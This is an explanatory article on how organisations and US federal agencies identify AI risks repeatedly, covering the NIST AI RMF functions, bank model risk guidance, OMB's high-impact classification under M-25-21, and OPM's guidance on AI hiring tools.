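# How organisations identify AI risks repeatedly, from proposal to re-evaluation

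## What a standing risk identification process is and how the NIST framework describes it

A standing risk identification process is a written procedure that an organisation applies to every AI system it proposes, buys, builds or changes. The organisation uses it to find and record what could go wrong, for whom and how, before anyone decides what to do about it. Banks, government agencies and AI laboratories have versions of this procedure under various names. Much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023.

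A standing risk identification process exists so that the review of an AI system doesn't depend on who happens to be looking. Even an excellent assessment of one system can't ensure that. Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their claims. A lawyer at the company worries about it, calls a meeting and commissions a report, which lists a dozen ways the chatbot could mislead a customer or leak personal data. Six months later, after the lawyer has changed jobs, the marketing department buys another chatbot with a company credit card. Nobody calls a meeting, and the chatbot goes live without review. Only the first chatbot was reviewed because the lawyer noticed it, not because the risks were different.

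The insurer lacks a repeatable process, meaning one in which two reviewers who receive the same proposal in different months should reach the same result, or at least be able to see why they didn't. Reviewers need a fixed set of questions, so that the answer to "whose data does it use?" isn't missing from half the files. They also need written criteria, such as a rule that any use affecting someone's access to a loan, a job or medical care counts as high risk, because a colleague can't apply another reviewer's unwritten sense of risk. A named person has to make the decision, because if a committee only comments and no one approves, there is no one to ask about it later. The organisation also has to record the answers, the decision and the reasons, so that a year later someone can tell whether a change to the system has made the old conclusion wrong.

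A standing process can still reach the wrong conclusion. A questionnaire with no question about disabled users will miss risks to them every time. But because the omission is in a document, someone can find it and fix it for all systems at once.

### The four parts of the process

The process begins with intake, when someone describes a proposed AI use, records it in an inventory of the organisation's AI systems and uses, and sends it to the right level of review. The use also gets a risk tier at this stage, which determines how much review and testing it needs. A tool that tidies up meeting notes might need a one-page form, while one that decides benefit claims might need months of work, including an impact assessment. This document sets out the system's purpose, data, likely effects on people and planned safeguards.

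It makes sense to register uses as well as pieces of software. One department may use a language model to summarise minutes while another uses the same model to rank job applicants, and a single entry for the model would hide the riskier use, ranking applicants.

Much also depends on where the organisation is in the supply chain. A developer builds a model or system, and a deployer puts it to use. An insurer that buys its chatbot, for example, is a deployer. It usually can't inspect the training data, and it may not learn that the vendor has replaced the underlying model until customers start getting odd answers. A company can be both, and a bank that adapts a purchased model with its own data is somewhere in between.

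The organisation then runs two kinds of tests. One is red teaming, also called adversarial evaluation, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully or fail. Testers of the claims chatbot might pose as customers and try to talk it into revealing someone else's file. If 12 of 200 attempts work, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour, is 6%. This rate means little without a description of the attempts, because better attackers would get a higher one, and the same attackers might too if they had another week.

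Bias testing measures whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. A common measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group the system selects most often. If a hiring tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women for interviews, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The ratio measures differences in results but not in errors. A tool can select men and women at the same rate and still make far more mistakes about the women, so a procedure that requires a bias test is incomplete unless it names the measure.

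The remaining part is a list of re-evaluation triggers, the events or dates that oblige the organisation to reopen an earlier assessment. Dates can be as simple as a review every twelve months, but events take more thought. One such event is a material change, which is a change to a system, its data or its use that is large enough to make the earlier assessment unreliable. For example, if the insurer lets its chatbot approve small claims as well as explain them, the old assessment won't cover the risks of approving claims. Another is drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance after deployment. Drift happens without anyone deciding on it, so there is no change request and the organisation can detect it only through monitoring.

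Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Someone has to accept it or stop the project, and the acceptance holds only for the system as it was when tested. The triggers for re-evaluation are therefore part of risk identification, not just maintenance.

### What banks were already doing

Banks were doing much of this before anyone else needed it for AI. They rely on statistical models to estimate things such as a borrower's likelihood of default, and a bad model can lose money for years before anyone notices. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management. The guidance, known as SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter, asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, validate them, and monitor them in use. Validation means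 checking that a model's reasoning is sound and that its estimates match actual outcomes. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the guidance in 2017.

Intake recognisably descends from the inventory, and re-evaluation triggers descend from monitoring. Red teaming has no close counterpart, because users don't converse with something like a loan default model. Validators check whether such a model's estimates are right, while red teamers test what a hostile or merely unusual user can get a system to do.

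On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with new guidance, numbered SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve. The OCC bulletin that announced it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), describes several limits. A "model" is now a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. It also excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that take actions, such as sending a payment, with little supervision), because the regulators regard both as novel and rapidly evolving.

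The guidance that had taught banks to list and check their models therefore did not cover the systems that were spreading fastest. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that bankers must now sort out many questions about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June opinion piece in the same trade newspaper, is more sympathetic to the regulators. It argues that they kept quiet because the technology moves too fast for any fixed framework, and that governance still applies. The bulletin's wording supports this explanation, but a bank that has to approve a chatbot next week faces the same questions whatever the regulators' motive.

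In the April bulletin, the regulators also promised to issue a request for information (a formal call for public comment) on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. Meanwhile, regulators were privately asking banks about AI, both in writing and in conversation, without prescribing anything. They do not appear to have issued the request by early December 2026.

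What did come out, on 4 November, was a framework for bank examiners, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title needs explaining. Following an executive order of autumn 2026, federal agencies have begun to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", so the document is about credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service, and not about a machine that outthinks everyone. It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. (A footnote discloses that the OCC prepared it with the help of AI.)

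For intake, the most useful suggestion in OCC (2026) is that risk classification may rest on the potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The April definition of a model excludes rule-following software, so a bank that used it to decide what enters its AI inventory might never register such an agent.

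The examiner framework also contains something close to a re-evaluation trigger. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use before deployment and again when material changes occur, and may revisit its privacy analysis when the model, provider, data or purpose changes. The framework creates no requirements for banks, but the firm notes that it shows what examiners might consider. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have guidance of this kind, with questions, documents and risk tiers published by their umbrella group that examiners may use.

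### The NIST framework and its four functions

Unlike bank regulators' guidance, the framework from NIST, the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards, is meant for any sector and any use of AI. Congress called for it in a 2020 act, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page gives the release date as 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary, though federal agencies have binding minimum practices of their own for some uses.

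NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the framework's working part in full, as four functions. An organisation sets its policy in GOVERN, establishes a system's context and finds the risks in MAP, tests and tracks them in MEASURE, and acts on them in MANAGE. The functions divide into 19 categories, which divide into 72 subcategories, each a one-sentence description of an outcome. GOVERN 1.6, for example, describes an organisation that has mechanisms to inventory its AI systems and has given those mechanisms resources in line with its risk priorities. NIST doesn't specify how the organisation should achieve this.

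NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explains that GOVERN applies to all stages of an organisation's risk management, whereas an organisation can apply MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE to one particular system at one particular stage. An organisation could therefore map a single chatbot well and still have no standing process. A standing process also needs GOVERN, through which the organisation commits to mapping the next system.

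GOVERN also includes most of what a repeatable process needs. GOVERN 1.3 covers procedures for deciding how much risk management a system needs, which is what risk tiers do. GOVERN 2.1 covers documented roles, and GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. GOVERN 4.2 calls for teams to document the risks and potential impacts of what they build or use. Only the fixed set of questions falls under another function, MAP.

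### MAP, category by category

The first of MAP's five categories, MAP 1, covers context. The insurer's team would write down what the claims chatbot is for, who will use it and what they will expect, which laws and norms apply, where it will run, and what good or harm it could do. NIST also wants the team to record the assumptions behind those answers. The team should span several disciplines and backgrounds. It should record the company's goals for AI, the business value of this use, and the company's risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is willing to accept. It should also collect requirements from the people concerned, such as respect for users' privacy.

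In MAP 2, the team categorises the system by the task it performs and the method it uses, such as a classifier, a generative model or a recommender. The team also documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will use and oversee its output. It might note, for example, that the chatbot has no access to policies sold before a certain year and that a clerk sees the chatbot's answers only when a customer complains. MAP 2 also covers the scientific groundwork for later tests, such as whether the available data represent the people concerned.

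In MAP 3, the team examines the system's capabilities and intended use alongside its benefits and costs. The costs include non-monetary ones that follow from errors, such as the distress of a customer who is wrongly told that the company has refused a claim. The team then specifies the scope of application, because nobody can later recognise that the chatbot's use has been extended unless someone wrote down its limits at the start. The team also considers whether operators are proficient enough to work with the system and how human oversight will work.

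In MAP 4, the team maps the technical and legal risks of each component of the system, including third-party software and data. One such risk is infringing someone's intellectual property. The team also identifies the company's internal controls for each component. This may be the hardest category for a deployer, since the vendor has most of the information needed.

In MAP 5, the team estimates the likelihood and size of each impact on individuals, groups, communities, organisations and society. It bases these estimates on the expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. NIST supplies no scale for either estimate. The category also provides for regular contact with the people who build, use or are affected by the system, so that the team can learn of unexpected impacts.

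After MAP, the organisation should know enough to make an initial go/no-go decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system, even if it hasn't tested anything yet. The decision can settle whether the use is appropriate and whether it needs AI at all. The insurer, for example, might conclude that a good search tool would be enough. If the organisation decides to go ahead, MEASURE and MANAGE follow.

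MAP doesn't end there, because NIST makes it "incumbent on Framework users" to keep applying the function as context, capabilities, risks, benefits and potential impacts evolve. This is about as close as the voluntary framework comes to imposing a duty, and it is the basis for re-evaluation triggers. It covers changes in the world around a system as well as changes to the system. If the insurer leaves its chatbot alone but starts selling policies to a new group of customers, the context has changed and the earlier mapping is out of date.

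### Testing belongs to MEASURE, and decisions to MANAGE

Red teaming and bias testing are tests, so they formally belong to MEASURE. Under MEASURE 2.6, the organisation regularly evaluates the system for safety and shows that its residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance and that it can fail safely. MEASURE 2.7 covers security and resilience, and MEASURE 2.11 covers fairness and bias. Under related subcategories, organisations should start with the most significant risks and document those they will not or cannot measure (MEASURE 1.1), involve assessors who were not front-line developers of the system (MEASURE 1.3), and test under conditions similar to deployment (MEASURE 2.3).

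Eight of the thirteen subcategories of MEASURE 2, including the three on safety, security and bias, contain the phrase "as identified in the map function". The organisation decides in MAP what it will test. If nobody at the insurer thought of customers who write in Spanish, nothing in MEASURE 2.11 will prompt a test in Spanish.

In practice, mapping and measuring overlap. Red teamers find risks that nobody mapped, which is one good reason to hire them. NIST says the process should be iterative, with cross-references between functions, and MEASURE 3.1 covers unanticipated and emergent risks as well as known ones. A sensible procedure therefore adds red-team findings to the intake record and also sends them to whoever decides on the launch.

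That decision falls under MANAGE, which has four categories. In MANAGE 1 the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. It already made an initial go/no-go decision, but now it has test results. The organisation ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, then decides whether to mitigate, transfer (through insurance, for instance), avoid or accept those of high priority. It then documents the residual risk for end users and for downstream companies that acquire the system.

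MANAGE 2 covers strategy over the life of the system. The organisation weighs the resources needed against alternatives that don't use AI, and maintains the value of what it has deployed. It also follows a procedure when a previously unknown risk is discovered, and assigns responsibility for switching the system off if its performance or results are inconsistent with the intended use. MANAGE 3 covers third parties. The organisation regularly monitors outside resources and, separately, the pre-trained models on which a developer builds. MANAGE 4 covers the period after launch. The organisation has monitoring plans that include ways to capture user input, handle appeals, respond to incidents and manage change. It also makes continual improvements and tells the people concerned, including affected communities, about incidents and errors.

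The four parts of a standing process fall across the functions unevenly.

| Part | GOVERN | MAP | MEASURE | MANAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 1.6 inventory | 1.1 purpose, setting and laws; 1.5 risk tolerance; 2.1 task and method; 3.3 scope; 4.1 legal and third-party risks; 5.1 likelihood and size of impacts | | 1.1 decision to proceed |
| Red teaming | | | 2.6 safety; 2.7 security and resilience | |
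| Bias testing | | | 2.11 fairness and bias | |
| Re-evaluation triggers | 1.5 monitoring and periodic review | 1.4 renewed look at business value or context | | 2.3 unknown risks; 2.4 switching off; 3.1 third-party resources; 3.2 pre-trained models; 4.1 monitoring and change management; 4.3 incidents and errors |

The framework covers intake well enough that an organisation could turn the intake row into a usable form in an afternoon, with roughly one question per subcategory. The testing rows have less detail, with a single sentence covering all of bias testing. The triggers row is long but slightly misleading, because most of its entries describe activities that would produce a reason to reopen an assessment, and none of them requires anyone to reopen it. MAP 1.4 comes closest, but for existing systems it covers only the business value or the context of business use. GOVERN 1.5 includes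 setting how often to review the risk management process and its outcomes, which isn't quite the same as reassessing a particular system, such as the claims chatbot in March.

### What NIST leaves to the user

An organisation that adopts the framework still has to supply several things itself, starting with thresholds. Under MEASURE 2.6, residual risk must not exceed the risk tolerance, but under MAP 1.5 the organisation determines that tolerance. It therefore sets the pass mark for its own safety test in advance. A cautious insurer might refuse to launch at an attack success rate of 1% while another might launch at 10%, and both would have met the wording of MEASURE 2.6.

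The Core also leaves test methods open. It doesn't mention red teaming by name, and MEASURE 2.11 doesn't specify impact ratio or any other measure of bias. Separately, NIST released a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework in August 2026 (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes it as a four-stage method by which organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A November draft from NIST (2026) adds a common terminology for attacks on AI agents. The TEVV-Athlon draft should help an organisation design a test, but the organisation will apparently still have to choose the score that counts as failure.

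The Core also has no list of triggers. An organisation has to decide for itself whether to reopen the assessment when the vendor releases a new model version, the number of users doubles, or three complaints arrive in a week. Incidents are an obvious trigger, but the groundwork for managing them is unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting in May of more than 400 people from government, industry and academia. The areas for future work include sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A deployer can't treat an incident at its vendor as a trigger if it never hears about it.

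The NIST framework is open to the criticism that nobody can check whether an organisation conforms to it. Organisations may choose categories and subcategories according to their resources, and may perform the functions in almost any order once governance is in place. A company that applies five subcategories and one that applies all 72 can both truthfully say they use the framework, so a customer or regulator learns very little from that claim. A certifiable standard, such as the AI management standard from the international standards body ISO, at least gives an outside auditor requirements to check.

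The actions in the NIST framework's Core "do not constitute a checklist", and NIST describes the Playbook, a companion collection of suggested actions for each subcategory, as "neither a checklist nor set of steps". Users may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. Because the framework is meant for organisations of every size and sector, it can't set one threshold for both a hospital and a video-game studio.

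That justifies leaving the numbers out of the framework, but not out of an organisation's own procedure. Under GOVERN 1.4, an organisation establishes its risk management process through transparent policies and procedures, which is a reason to include the numbers there. If the insurer has committed in writing to repeating its red-team test within 30 days of a new model version, an auditor can easily check whether it did, but can't say much about whether the insurer "follows NIST".

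### Where the revision stands

NIST is revising the framework but does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so organisations still use version 1.0. Part of the brief for the revision comes from the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, in which the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

Those deletions may have little effect on a standing process, though that is a guess until a draft exists. GOVERN 3, the category on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, is the most likely to be removed or rewritten, and the wording on demographic diversity in MAP 1.2 could also go. Bias testing is based on MEASURE 2.11, which uses the phrase "fairness and bias". That phrase is not on the list, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the editors will treat it as related to the terms that are.

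NIST originally planned to update the Playbook about twice a year, but now plans to update it after revising the framework. In the meantime, it has published supplements to the existing text. A July 2024 profile proposes actions for risks particular to generative AI, and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure followed in April 2026. The revision may change the framework's numbering, so an organisation that cites "MAP 5.1" or "MANAGE 4.1" in its own procedure would do well to add "version 1.0".

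## How US federal agencies decide which AI uses need scrutiny

The NIST framework is voluntary, but US federal agencies must follow an intake procedure from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The procedure is in memorandum M-25-21, which OMB's director signed on 3 April 2025. The document, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to list their AI uses, identify those that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, and either apply seven safeguards to those uses or stop them.

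The procedure has only two risk tiers, "high-impact" and everything else, so a single classification largely determines how much scrutiny a use gets. If an agency classifies a use as high-impact, it has to test it, write an impact assessment and monitor it for as long as it runs. For any other use, the agency has to do little more than list it in an inventory.

### What goes into the inventory

Each agency has to inventory its AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Even a simple machine-learning model with few parameters counts as AI, but software that only follows human-written rules doesn't. The bank regulators' new guidance likewise excludes such software from its definition of a model.

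OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out how agencies should list their AI uses. They list uses, not products, from the development stage to the year after retirement. They can group twenty common uses, such as transcribing meetings, drafting documents and writing code, into a collective entry, but any that is high-impact needs its own. An agency that is unsure whether to list something should list it. On the form, the agency describes the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its data and its vendor, and names any demographic variables the model uses. It may keep an entry private for legal reasons but not to avoid embarrassment.

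Agencies classified 445 of the 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 inventory as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of the 445. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, gives the same number of high-impact uses, 12.3% of the total. GovExec reports that the total number of uses rose 105% in a year, while Brookings reports 69%, apparently because they start from different totals for 2024.

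Either figure overstates how much the government's use of AI has grown. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to listing research uses that the agency used to leave out, according to the trade news site FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. An inventory measures what people report, and the same caution applies to the risk tiers, which the same people report.

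### What makes a use high-impact

A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These are:

- civil rights, civil liberties and privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
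- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure and public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

The phrase "a principal basis" causes most of the difficulty. The indefinite article allows a decision to have more than one. Agencies also can't avoid the high-impact label just by having a human approve the result, because Vought's memorandum says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But a footnote adds that AI may be part of a sensitive decision process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. The memorandum's discussion of risk includes AI that "merely informs" a decision, even though the seven safeguards may not apply to such AI.

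OMB lists fifteen categories of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact, so that classification depends less on who does the classifying. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk that a foreign national poses, deciding on loans and benefits, detecting fraud against government services, and screening, hiring or firing federal employees. The presumption is limited to AI in these categories "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an official could argue that it does not cover a tool that only supports the decision.

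An agency can avoid some or all of the safeguards by three routes.

| Route | Who decides | Grounds | What the agency may skip | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determination that a presumed use isn't high-impact | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | The use doesn't meet the definition | All seven practices | Public summary with reasons; the chief AI officer can reverse it at any time |
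| Pilot | The chief AI officer, who certifies it | Limited scale and duration, with a way for people to opt in or out where possible | Practices that aren't practicable during the pilot | Central record |
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who can't delegate the decision | A written risk assessment finds that a practice would raise overall risk or block critical operations | Only the practices named in the waiver | Report to OMB within 30 days, yearly recertification, public summary |

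Every agency must appoint a chief AI officer, a senior official who is told about a determination but doesn't have to approve it. OMB also sets no numerical limits for "limited scale and duration", so a pilot could run for a month in one office or for a year in ten offices.

Agencies apply these rules through different processes. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) compared compliance plans from autumn 2025. The Energy Department described a working group with a checklist for spotting high-impact uses. The Transportation Department has a review committee for safety, rights and security, and a mandatory system that tracks each determination. The Labor Department uses an impact assessment form. Two agencies could therefore examine the same tool quite differently, although both apply the same definition.

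### What the upper tier requires

The seven minimum practices for a high-impact use are:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment and keep it up to date.
3. Monitor performance, security and harmful effects after launch, including changes in the system, its data or its context.
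4. Train the people who operate it, and repeat the training.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Offer users and the public a way to comment, and use their comments.

An agency that buys a tool often can't see its code or data. It must still test the tool, either by querying it and checking the outputs or by giving the vendor evaluation data and getting the results. Vought doesn't prescribe red teaming or any particular measure of bias, so the agency chooses its tests, as it does under NIST's MEASURE function.

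The impact assessment covers many of the same topics as NIST's MAP. The agency states the AI's purpose and the benefit it expects compared with how it does the job now. It summarises the data, including any information about legally protected groups, and explains why the data suit the purpose. It describes possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and its plans to prevent harms such as unlawful discrimination. It also adds up costs and savings.

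The remaining items cover the decision based on this description. An independent reviewer, who works for the agency but took no part in development, looks for concerns and gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who signs to accept the risk. The reviewer has no veto, but an official who signs despite a written objection leaves a record of doing so, which should make them consider the decision more carefully.

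The assessment must also include a schedule for periodic reassessment and requirements for reassessment after a "significant modification", which is similar to a material change. OMB's examples are changes to the AI's functionality, underlying structure or performance, and significant changes to the context, scope or purpose of its use. These changes count as significant modifications if they make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. OMB sets no thresholds, so someone at the agency has to notice when a change has had that effect.

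### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had 365 days to document that they met the seven practices. From 3 April 2026, they had to stop any high-impact use that didn't comply. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and published the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The VA had the most compliance work to do and seems to have done it. It filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other deployed uses or moved them to pre-deployment, which exempted them from the requirements. If the VA really stopped using those four, the rule worked as intended. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the requirements.

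Other agencies' records were less complete. A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that monitoring rules were still in progress and no independent review had been completed. The State Department's entries for its two remaining high-impact uses contained no information about an appeal process. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither posted updated inventories nor replied. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but it was also using Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. When the department posted its inventory in January, FedScoop found that the app was in active use although several minimum practices were unfinished.

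Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about safeguards. A safeguard may exist even if its field is blank, but nobody outside the agency can tell.

Two agencies shortened their lists of high-impact uses by reclassifying some of them. The Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with an AI-powered records management system, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use hadn't yet met all the requirements. These changes may well be correct. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a general office assistant, and it seems unlikely that any decision about someone's rights would depend on it. But if the changes are correct, the earlier classifications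 were wrong, and the agencies corrected them around the date when misclassifying a use began to have serious consequences for them.

Waivers were rare. None of the 20 or so compliance plans from the previous autumn reported an approved one. In April the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in force. Its chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. However, the department classified the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need the review.

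### A tool that rates job applicants

Suppose an agency receives 400 applications for one post and wants a tool to summarise and score each one. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, explained how to classify such tools. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) gives OPM's reading of M-25-21, which OPM developed in consultation with OMB. Agencies remain responsible for deciding how to classify their own tools.

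The tool starts in the upper tier because pre-employment screening and hiring are on the list of uses presumed to belong there. The agency then asks whether the output is a principal basis for a decision. OPM wants the agency to answer by identifying what actually justifies the decision in its documented workflow, and a human signature isn't enough to settle the question.

OPM typically does not treat the summaries as a principal basis for a decision if an authorised official reviews the whole application package, judges it against the eligibility requirements, and justifies the decision from the underlying record. The official should be someone who would reach the same result from the source documents alone. For the scores, the official must also be able to check how the tool arrived at each one by tracing it to the crediting plan (the agency's adopted scheme for awarding points) and the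 applicant's own answers. If nobody can check this, the score itself is the basis of the decision, and the use is high-impact even if a human certifies it. The use is also high-impact if officials in practice just approve what the tool produces.

OPM argues that human oversight doesn't exempt a tool, but that "independent review, evaluation, and adoption supply the decision's own justification". For example, if an official rejects an applicant because the résumé shows two years of experience and the post requires five, the reason is in the résumé, and the software only helped to find it.

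Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the guidance generally a positive step but objected to this part. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries points out that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still escape the high-impact label. Summaries and recommendations about a candidate will logically strongly influence who gets the job, but without that label the agency need not apply the minimum practices. The dispute is about whether agencies that use the tool must also apply the safeguards. Neither side wants to ban it, and OPM reminds agencies that they may adopt high-impact AI.

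OPM uses "basis" to mean the reason that justifies a decision, while Anex-Ries is concerned with what caused it. The two can differ even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the official opens the 400 files in order of score, reads the first 50 with care and is tired by the 300th. Every rejection might cite a real gap in the applicant's résumé, but the ranking might still have determined who got a generous reading.

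OPM's conditions would largely prevent this if officials met them in full, but that takes a lot of time. Reading 400 complete applications at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours, while reading summaries at one minute each takes less than seven. Much of the time saved comes from reading less, which makes the review less independent. Agencies are under pressure to save that time because OPM wants to cut the average time to hire from 87 days to 80. They are also short of staff. An Agriculture Department official says so in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), although he was talking about IT work, not hiring.

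A determination that the tool isn't high-impact assumes that officials decide independently of it, but also removes the duty to carry out the pre-deployment testing that could check this. A good test would be to have officials decide a sample of applications without the tool's output, then compare the results with decisions made with it. Kupor partly addresses the problem by asking for sampling and quality assurance of screening outputs, which would catch wrong summaries but wouldn't necessarily catch an official who relies on accurate ones. OPM's model wording for determinations usefully commits the agency to revisiting the classification after a material change, or if testing or an audit shows that the review controls aren't working as documented.

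### Why people classify low

Officials can disagree about how to classify an AI use even when the workflow is simple, as with a fraud-detection pilot at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies. The SBA had reported no high-impact uses to OMB. In September 2026 its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, found that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans, and the pilot wasn't in the inventory. The inspector general considered it high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

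The inspector general seems to be right, because loans and fraud detection are among the categories OMB presumes to be high-impact. The managers might have relied on the exemption for pilots, but that requires a certification and a central record. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a process for identifying high-impact uses.

Disorganisation explains some of what went wrong. The SBA published its first inventory only in March 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reports that SBA officials couldn't work out why there were no earlier ones, and that they cited missing documentation and staff turnover (GAO, 2026). The insurer in the previous section had the same problem when it lost its review after the lawyer left.

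Even a well-organised agency has a reason to put an AI use in a lower tier, however, because the people who assign the tier can avoid the duties that come with a higher one. OMB encourages agencies to let officials who are accountable for a programme's results identify and accept its AI risks, at the lowest appropriate level. Those officials know the work best, but they also want the tool, and they lose it if it is classified as high-impact and fails a requirement. The independent reviewer can't correct a classification that is too low, because the review is part of the impact assessment, which only high-impact uses need.

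The three routes out of the safeguards also take different amounts of work. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a personal decision by the chief AI officer and a yearly renewal, and it removes only the practices it names, while a determination that a use is not high-impact requires a written explanation and removes all seven practices. As one would expect, the 2025 inventory contains almost no waivers but 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact and then determined were not, according to FedScoop.

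Some of those 110 determinations are surely right, since the presumed categories are broad. Brookings offers a better check, because it matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. The Biden administration had labelled its riskier uses "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". Of the matched uses with those labels, agencies kept 175, or 85%, in the upper tier and downgraded 32. For more than half of the downgrades, they said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Only eight uses moved up. This is a modest shift towards lower classification, and the change in labels may account for part of it.

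It is harder to explain why the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classified only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, when the VA put 59% of its uses in that tier. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* describes a tool for an office that receives hundreds of forms a day about the safety of migrant children it has released from its care. In 2024 HHS said that the tool would recommend which forms staff should read first, and labelled it safety-impacting. A very similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, which HHS determined wasn't high-impact. HHS may have dropped the riskier function, in which case the tier did some good, or it may only have changed the description. The justification, which Anex-Ries complained was only two sentences long, is too short to tell. FedScoop later found that Homeland Security's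 border agency had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving any justification.

OPM's chief information officer thinks the incentives push agencies towards high classification instead. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* (Starr) argues that an HR employee who tries AI risks being accused of misuse, while others get the benefits of faster hiring. Agencies therefore assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact, and many did nothing. This is plausible, and compatible with the pull towards low classification. An employee who fears blame and has no stake in the tool will classify high, whereas a manager with a backlog and a signed contract will classify low. The tier therefore reflects the classifier's position as well as the risk.

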